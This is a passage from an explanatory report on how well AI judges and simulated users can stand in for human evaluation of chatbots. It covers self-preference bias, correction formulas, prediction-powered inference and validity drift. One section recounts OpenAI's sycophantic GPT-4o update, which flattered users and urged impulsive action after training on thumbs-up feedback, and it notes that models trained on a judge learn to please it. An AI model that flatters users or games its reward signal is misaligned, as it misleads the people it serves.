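| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 95.1% | 78.3% | 37.7% | 48.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash approved more than 90% of replies from every model it graded, so its scores barely separate good assistants from bad ones. GPT-5.2 was much stricter, except with OpenAI's models. It ranked itself first and two other GPT models next, while the trained judge ranked GPT-5.2 second from last of the 26 models.

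The researchers conclude that AI judges strongly prefer replies from their own model family, but their results include exceptions. In direct comparisons on 500 messages, GPT-5.2 chose the OpenAI model's reply over a competitor's 76% to 83% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its own replies 74% to 84% of the time. However, Claude Opus 4.7 preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to its own 74% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost evenly split when comparing the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies with those of Claude or GPT-5.1.

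So the evidence for a general bias is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have favoured its own replies partly because they were good, since Claude and the trained judge also rated them highly. Quality is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5.2's ranking. Researchers would need users' reactions to these replies to settle the question, but no users saw them.

The trained judge could also favor models from its own family, because it is a Hunyuan model. Among the 17 models that all four judges graded, Hunyuan 3 Preview ranked ninth under both the trained judge and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14th under Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16th under GPT-5.2. These rankings don't clearly indicate a bias or rule one out.

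Five experts compared pairs of replies without knowing the trained judge's verdicts. In one test of 30 sampled pairs, the judge had approved one reply in each pair and rejected the other. The experts preferred the approved reply 83.3% of the time on average, but with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. This is good evidence that the judge does better than chance when it rates two replies to the same message clearly differently.

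A sample of 30 pairs is too small to validate a ranking of 26 models, many of which are only a few points apart. The experts preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro in 63% of comparisons, which agrees with the judge's ranking but could also be due to chance. The experts were also outsiders, and similar experts in the earlier test had found it hard to predict what the assistant's users would like.

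Hong and colleagues used the trained judge's scores to test whether newer models give users a better experience. Across 16 models, release date and score had a rank correlation of 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.85, so the true link could be almost absent or very strong. When they left out the smaller, cheaper models, the correlation fell to 0.48 and was no longer statistically significant. The result is weak support for the researchers' view that progress in AI models brings users only modest benefits, because the interval is wide and errors in the judge would tend to hide a real link.

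### Two earlier methods from Microsoft

Developers can also use feedback to write a judge's instructions, which requires less data than training a model. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, SPUR. A language model derives a rubric from conversations with satisfied and dissatisfied users, and a judge then applies the rubric to new conversations. A developer can read the rubric to see the judge's criteria, which are much harder to see in a reward model.

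Later tests of SPUR have been disappointing, although they used it to judge single replies instead of whole conversations. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) found that it did relatively poorly, and suggests that a method for whole conversations may not suit this task. Wang and colleagues built a similar judge on Qwen3-8B. Their judge had an F1 of 0.30 for finding dissatisfied users, the best of the five judges that had no information about the individual user. The same model with a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.37. The SPUR-style judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ratings, but they were yes/no, which can't closely match a five-point scale.

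Wang and colleagues also trained two scorers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, but the scores had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.04 with users' ratings. The researchers think they had too few labelled replies for such varied users and tasks. Training on feedback therefore doesn't guarantee a useful judge, and the UXBench result may depend on a much larger model and thousands of examples.

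Microsoft's search engine Bing is a more encouraging example. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) is about producing labels that record whether a web page is relevant to a search. Companies usually hire people to write these labels, but they didn't make the search themselves and can misunderstand what the searcher wanted. For example, a labeller may not realise that someone typed a company's name to reach its website. If most labellers make the same mistake, collecting more labels won't fix it.

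The researchers instead collected a small set of careful judgments from people who had done the searches themselves. They tried different models and prompts, kept the combination whose labels best matched those judgments, and used it to label pages in bulk. They report that the chosen model's labels agreed with the searchers' judgments better than those of any group of human labellers they studied, including trained ones.

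Thomas and colleagues could not predict how the wording of the prompt would affect the results. In an experiment on a public collection, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.38 with the original assessors under the plainest prompt, but telling it that it was a "search quality rater" lowered this to 0.32. They conclude that a developer still needs high-quality human labels to find out whether a prompt works. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Bing's relevance assessor that other researchers have since built.

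Relevance is easier to predict than satisfaction. The judge assesses one page for one search, and in the public experiment some prompts included a written description of what the searcher was looking for. The searchers had also judged the pages carefully, whereas a chatbot user may press a feedback button in half a second. Relevance leaves out part of what searchers care about, since labels for a document's usefulness later predicted satisfaction better. But the method is cheap, and a chatbot developer could use it to choose a judge before trying to train one.

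### Is feedback too noisy to learn from?

Much of the feedback in a conversation is in the user's next message, such as a request to label an axis that the assistant left unlabeled. Liu, Zhang and Choi studied such messages in two large public collections of chatbot conversations (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). They read 109 conversations closely and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all negative.

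Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a chatbot for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. Some praised it to encourage further harmful answers. An evaluator trained on this praise would learn to rate harmful answers highly.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from the original question alone, and trained two small models on each set. The models trained on answers written with the complaints in view scored better on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons, but worse in all four on WildBench, a benchmark with longer and more complex questions. In one comparison, the WildBench score was 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them.

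GPT-4 graded both benchmarks, though, and a judge can miss the improvement that a user asked for. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such misses make feedback look less useful than it is. They put errors into good answers to programming, mathematics and logic questions. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 86.3% of the errors on its own and 95.6% when it received feedback explaining the fix.

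A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two corrected versions without seeing the feedback. In 205 cases, only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, and the judge chose that version 54.6% of the time. In the rest, it called a tie or preferred the answer that was still wrong. The same model had judged which answers were fixed when it was told what to look for. The feedback gave the judge information that it needed and could not easily work out.

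With real complaints, the judge chose the answer that had addressed the complaint in 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. These figures are less reliable because people agreed with the model less about whether the real complaints had been resolved (a kappa of 0.24) than they did for the artificial errors (0.81). The researchers also found that the long answers were too difficult for people to compare directly, so they have no human verdicts to compare with the judge's.

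Both groups may be partly right. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real complaints and found that only 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Others were personal. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan. A model trained on this complaint might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. Feedback can therefore help correct one answer but still be noisy data for training a model that serves all users.

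### When users like the wrong thing

Even an evaluator that predicted users' reactions perfectly would be seriously limited, because people sometimes like replies that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

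Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which measure a model's performance on fixed sets of tasks, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, and the results suggested they liked the new version.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some were worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the users who had tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

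OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. After two days of watching how people used the model, it changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

For this update, OpenAI had also trained the model on user feedback, by adding a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the problem worse.

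OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures. The update combined several changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that signal contributed.

A more accurate judge of user satisfaction would not have prevented the release, because real users reacted favourably to the update in the A/B test and an accurate judge would have predicted that. Using such a judge for training is riskier than using it to monitor a product, because training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge rewards. For example, the trained judge in UXBench favoured replies with a direct, conversational opening. Users may well prefer that style too, but a model trained with this judge might learn to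 sound direct without giving better answers.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Sycophancy is a better target for a model-based evaluator than satisfaction, because the evaluator can often detect from the text whether a reply endorses a false claim or a reckless plan.

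In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be closer to what is good for users, but it takes longer to measure, and a person can stay happy for months with a chatbot that flatters them.

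## How much human testing can automated evaluation replace?

No judge tested so far predicts users' reactions well enough to replace asking them, but a weak predictor can still save work. To estimate how much, suppose that 10% of the refund agent's users are dissatisfied and that its developer uses a judge with the error rates Claude Opus 4.7 had on UXBench. The judge catches 61.5% of the conversations that left a user dissatisfied (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 10.9% of the others (its false-alarm rate).

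### From flags to a rate

In 1,000 conversations, 100 users are dissatisfied and 900 are satisfied. The judge flags about 62 of the dissatisfied users and 98 of the satisfied ones. That makes 160 flags, or 16.0% of conversations, and only 39% of the flags are correct.

The flags help someone looking for problems. One in 2.6 flagged conversations involves a dissatisfied user, compared with one in ten in a random sample, so a reviewer who reads only flagged conversations can find the same number of dissatisfied users as in a random sample with about a quarter of the reading. But the flags miss 38 of the 100 dissatisfied users.

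As a measure of dissatisfaction, 16.0% is far too high. The developer can correct it if the judge's error rates are known. If x is the true rate, then

flagged rate = detection rate × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

and solving for x gives

x = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.160 − 0.109) / (0.615 − 0.109), or about 0.10. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

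An uncorrected rate can also be right by chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain value and too low when it is above that value. For this judge, the value is 22%. At Trendyol, 23% of the shoppers who gave ratings were dissatisfied, so the judge's uncorrected rate would have been almost correct, and its developer might have concluded that it needed no correction.

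The formula assumes that error rates measured on UXBench also hold for the refund agent's users. Half the UXBench cases were bad, but that proportion doesn't affect the error rates because each is measured within one group, the satisfied or the dissatisfied. The rates can change if the cases within a group differ from UXBench's. UXBench selected bad cases partly for their severity, and a judge may miss milder disappointments more often. If the judge caught only 45% of the refund agent's dissatisfied users, the corrected rate would be 6.7% instead of 10%.

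The error rates are also estimates, and dividing by 0.506 roughly doubles any error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. With error rates measured on 1,000 good and 1,000 bad cases, the corrected rate has a margin of about 3.5 percentage points either way, however many conversations the judge evaluates. The developer could get the same margin by directly asking a random sample of about 280 users. Measuring a judge's error rates on 2,000 cases is therefore worthwhile only if the developer can reuse those rates for many estimates.

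Lee and colleagues get somewhat more precision from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. Their method starts with a small pilot, for example ten cases of each kind, and then collects more of the kind that contributes most to the uncertainty. When 90% of users are satisfied, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so using about 85% of the 2,000 labels on satisfied users would reduce the margin of error to 2.9 points. This is as good as asking roughly 425 users.

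### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know only whether a new version is better than the old one. Suppose actual dissatisfaction falls from 10% to 8%. The judge's flagged rate falls from 16.0% to 14.9%, which is about half the real improvement.

A smaller difference takes more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 3,200 true labels or 20,000 judged conversations per version. But at a cent each, judging the 40,000 conversations for both versions would cost $400, probably far less than persuading 6,400 users to answer a question.

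This only works if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both versions. Suppose the new version writes shorter replies, which users like but the judge sometimes marks as incomplete, and the judge's false-alarm rate on that version is 12.9% instead of 10.9%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users dissatisfied | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Judge's false-alarm rate | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| Judge flags | 16.0% | 16.8% |
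| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Corrected with each version's own error rates | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The better version now looks worse. A 1.1-point difference in the false-alarm rate between the two versions cancels the real improvement, and any larger difference reverses the ranking. Judging more conversations only makes the wrong result look more certain. Applying the old version's error rates to both versions doubles the apparent gap.

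As a precaution, the developer could measure the false-alarm rate on each version, but reliably detecting a two-point difference in that rate would take about 4,100 labelled conversations with satisfied users per version. Comparing the two versions directly would take fewer labels, 3,200 per version.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of failure in real data. Two judges graded two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. Fiedler measures a judge by J, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a useless one and 0.506 for the judge in this example. In biology, the stronger judge had a J of 0.53 on one model's answers but only 0.18 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

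In mathematics the judges were more consistent, but one judge's raw verdicts still put the wrong model ahead by 4.6 points, when the true difference was 0.3 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with a confidence interval for the difference in J, before trusting a corrected comparison. The interval needs to include zero, but that doesn't prove that the error rates are equal. In the refund example, J differs by only 0.02 between the versions, which few developers would notice.

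Error rates can also vary within one system, for example between questions about shipping and those about refunds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that allows for such differences, but a developer still needs to know roughly how large they are.

### Adding a sample of users' answers

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids borrowing error rates from elsewhere. The judge reads every conversation, the developer collects true labels for a random sample, and the gap between the two on that sample corrects the judge's average:

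estimate = judge's rate on all conversations + (users' rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags the user as dissatisfied in 16% of 20,000 conversations. The developer surveys the users from 500 of these conversations, chosen at random, and 12% report that they were dissatisfied. The judge had flagged 17% of the same 500. Its rate was five points too high on the sample, so the estimated dissatisfaction rate for all 20,000 conversations is 16 − 5 = 11%.

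This estimate has no systematic error, whatever mistakes the judge makes, but it can be noisy. With this judge, its variance is 48% higher than if the developer had ignored the judge and used only the users' answers. The solution is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = users' rate + w × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate on the sample)

The best weight depends on how closely the judge's flags track users' answers, and here it is 0.34. The judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of all conversations, which suggests that the sample contained a few too many dissatisfied users. The estimate therefore falls from 12% to 11.7%.

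If the number of judged conversations is unlimited, the share of labels saved equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

ρ² = x(1 − x)(detection rate − false-alarm rate)² / [flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)]

For this judge, ρ² is 0.17, so 830 users' answers combined with the judge are as informative as 1,000 users' answers alone. The next table shows the same judge at other levels of dissatisfaction.

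| Users dissatisfied | Judge flags | Flags that are right | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 16.0% | 39% | 17% |
| 23% | 22.5% | 63% | 26% |
| 50% | 36.2% | 85% | 28% |

The judge saves the least human testing when dissatisfaction is rare, because false alarms then far outnumber correct flags. Results on a balanced test like UXBench therefore overstate how useful it would be for a good product.

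Saving 17% of the labels may not cover the cost of the judge. If each label costs $1, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 of them saves about $165 but spends $200 on judging 20,000 conversations at a cent each. At $20 a label, a more realistic price when experts do the labeling, the saving is about $3,300.

The developer can save more by using the judge to decide whom to ask. About 16% of the conversations in a random sample are flagged. Raising that share to about 31%, and then weighting the answers to correct for the oversampling, increases the saving from 17% to 29%. This works because the outcomes of flagged conversations are less certain.

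All of this requires answers from a random sample of users. If only one user in twenty replies to the survey, PPI corrects the judge towards the opinions of people who answer surveys. Outside raters are easier to recruit, but they also make mistakes. The experts who tried the UXBench task were right only about 70% of the time.

### Why the saving has a limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves two results about how many labels a judge can save. Both results assume that the truth and the judge's verdict are each yes or no, and that the labels come from a random sample.

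No other unbiased method does better than PPI with the best weight, and the saving can't exceed ρ², no matter how many conversations the judge grades. If a judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the success rate of the system it grades, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues had in mind newly released models, which may be better at a task than any available judge, but the condition also covers many satisfaction judges. The refund agent satisfies 90% of its users, and the judge is correct for 86% of all users. A judge that approved every conversation would be correct for 90%, so the theorem applies to any judge that is no more accurate than that, including all four tested at Trendyol.

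The limit is a best case. A judge that caught all 100 dissatisfied users in 1,000 but wrongly flagged another 100 people would be right 90% of the time, yet it would save only 44% of the labels. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge, savings almost always stayed below half, and on MMLU they were often much smaller. The exception was when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model.

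There are several ways around the theorem, and Dorner and colleagues discuss some of them:

- Checking may be easier than doing. A judge with a reference answer can be far more accurate than the system it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from half of the labels to three-quarters.
- The system may be weak. A company that uses a small, cheap model can have a much stronger one grade it.
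- The judge can give a probability instead of a yes or no. This helped in every comparison on MMLU, but a similar limit of one half still applied when the judge was weaker than the system.
- The developer can choose which conversations to label, as in the sampling plan above. In most of their tests on leading models, the judge still saved no more than half of the labels on top of what better sampling had already saved.

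The theorem assumes that the developer collects new labels for each system. With Lee and colleagues' correction, a developer could instead measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every later system without collecting new labels. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new system's success rate is very different, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI, by contrast, needs a labelled sample from the conversations that the developer is measuring. However, Fiedler's biology example shows how badly reused error rates can fail, and checking them requires new labels for each system, which removes much of the saving in labelling.

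Developers still need labels even when a judge's agreement with people is high. Dorner and colleagues show that if a developer knows only that a judge agrees with the truth 86% of the time, the average score it gives a system could be up to 14 points too high or too low. Two systems' scores would have to differ by more than 28 points before the developer could be sure which was better. Errors this large are rare in real judges, but a developer can rule them out for a particular judge only by using labels.

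### When a validated judge stops being valid

A judge's error rates may change after a developer has carefully tested it, even if the judge stays the same.

A judge that worked well on last year's systems can fail on better ones. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key for MMLU. They then simulated better versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet by correcting more and more of its wrong answers. GPT-4's key badly distorted the ranking. Once a system correctly answers every question that GPT-4 does, it can improve only on questions where the key is wrong. Correcting those answers never raises its score, and lowers it if the system's old answer matched the key.

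New users can have the same effect. The UXBench judge was trained on feedback from users of one Chinese assistant, and Hong and colleagues also ran it on three English-language benchmarks. It approved between 69% and 84% of the replies there on average, compared with 46% on UXBench. The English questions were probably easier to answer well, since the UXBench ones had already drawn complaints. But no English-speaking users rated the replies, so the judge's error rates on those benchmarks are unknown. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may expect more from AI systems as these improve. If so, users could come to dislike replies that once satisfied them, and a judge trained on old feedback would keep approving them.

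The most serious problem arises when developers build the judge into the product. Suppose the refund agent shows each draft reply to the judge and rewrites it until the judge approves. If each new draft has the same 10% chance of disappointing the user, dissatisfaction falls from 10% to about 4.6%. But the judge has already approved every final reply, including those that disappoint users, so it flags nothing, and the correction formula gives an impossible dissatisfaction rate of −22%.

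Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this is happening to search systems and to AI systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Researchers validate a judge against people's assessments of existing systems. Developers then use the same judge, or a similar one, to rank documents or filter training data, and human assessors confirm that their systems improve. But the next generation of systems produces what the judge scores highly, so the original validation no longer applies. Dietz compares this to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results of one search engine, which would give that engine a perfect score.

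Dietz lists four conditions for trusting a judge. It should be independent of the systems it grades. It should answer narrow questions a person can inspect. It should rely on material from people that a model could not have predicted, such as a list of facts a good answer must contain. People should provide new judgments in every round of evaluation. Dietz argues from other studies and doesn't measure how quickly a judge loses its validity.

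Dietz also argues that developers can't build human judgment into a system the way they can build in a model judge. That is true of an assessor who reads the system's replies next month. But developers can train a system to earn a particular kind of human rating, and new ratings of that kind then don't help much in testing it. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which were then a poor test of the result.

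Human evaluations are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had human experts assess how AI models handle executives' decisions, points out that a second group of experts would produce different numbers. The original experts also become unavailable over time, and adding new models eventually means repeating the whole study. One solution is to have each new group grade some of the old answers too, so that researchers can separate a change in the graders from a change in the models.

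PPI handles a deteriorating judge better than the correction formula does, because the developer can use each round's new sample to measure how well the judge's scores still track users' answers. In the rewriting example they don't track them at all, so the best weight for the judge's scores is zero and the estimate uses only users' answers. The result is still correct, but the judge no longer reduces the amount of human testing needed.

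### Simulate broadly, then repeat with people

The same approach can work for simulated users. A developer can compare many agents in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every subject area, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a different set to test it.

Prices from earlier studies give a rough budget. Suppose a developer wants to compare five agents on τ-bench's 165 tasks, with eight attempts at each task. That takes 6,600 conversations, and the simulated users cost about $1,500 at Yao and colleagues' price of $0.23 per conversation. The developer then has three people attempt each of 50 tasks with each of the two best agents. Those 300 conversations would cost between $1,600 and $1,950 at the prices Dou and colleagues paid. Neither figure includes the cost of running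 the agents.

A human test of this size can catch only large errors. If the agents succeed about 64% of the time, as Zhou and colleagues' agent did with people, 150 conversations with each agent can reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 1,450 conversations per agent and cost between $15,000 and $19,000, although giving both agents the same tasks would reduce both figures somewhat. The small test can therefore show that the apparent winner does much worse with people, but it can't show which of two similar agents is better. A developer who reports that the ranking stayed the same should also report how large a reversal the test could have missed.

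### Dividing the work

How much a developer can automate depends first on the goal. One judge reduces the reading needed to find unhappy customers by about three-quarters, but it reduces the number of survey answers needed to work out how many there are by only 17%.

| What the developer wants to know | What to automate | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent enter the refund correctly? | Code checks every conversation | Read a few accepted and rejected cases |
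| Was the reply accurate, safe and within policy? | A judge with specific criteria, and a reference where possible, grades every reply | Grade a random sample and anything the judge refuses to grade; use experts for specialist subjects |
| Which conversations went badly? | A judge selects conversations to read | Read those and some that it did not select |
| How many users are dissatisfied? | A judge makes the estimate slightly more precise | A random sample of users answers a question |
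| Which of several agents works best? | Simulated users test all of them | Repeat a smaller set with the leading agents |
| Are users better off? | Automated tests remove faulty versions | Take part in an A/B test or a randomised trial |

The stakes determine how much evidence a developer needs before making a change. If the developer rewords a greeting and can reverse the change within an hour, a judge's verdict and a look at a few conversations may be enough. A change to how the agent decides who gets a refund affects people's money, so the developer should release it to a small random group first and check what happened to them.

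For medical advice, a trial should come before general release, because an error can harm a patient before anyone notices it in the data. A trial may still not show whether the tool makes patients healthier, as happened with the later one in Nairobi. The developer can then report only that the tool improved clinicians' decisions.

Automated tests are more useful for rejecting a version than for approving one. If an agent sends refunds to the wrong card in simulation, the developer can fix the error without taking up users' time, provided someone has checked that the test is correct. An agent that passes is worth testing with people, and the money saved by rejecting the others early can pay for a larger trial.
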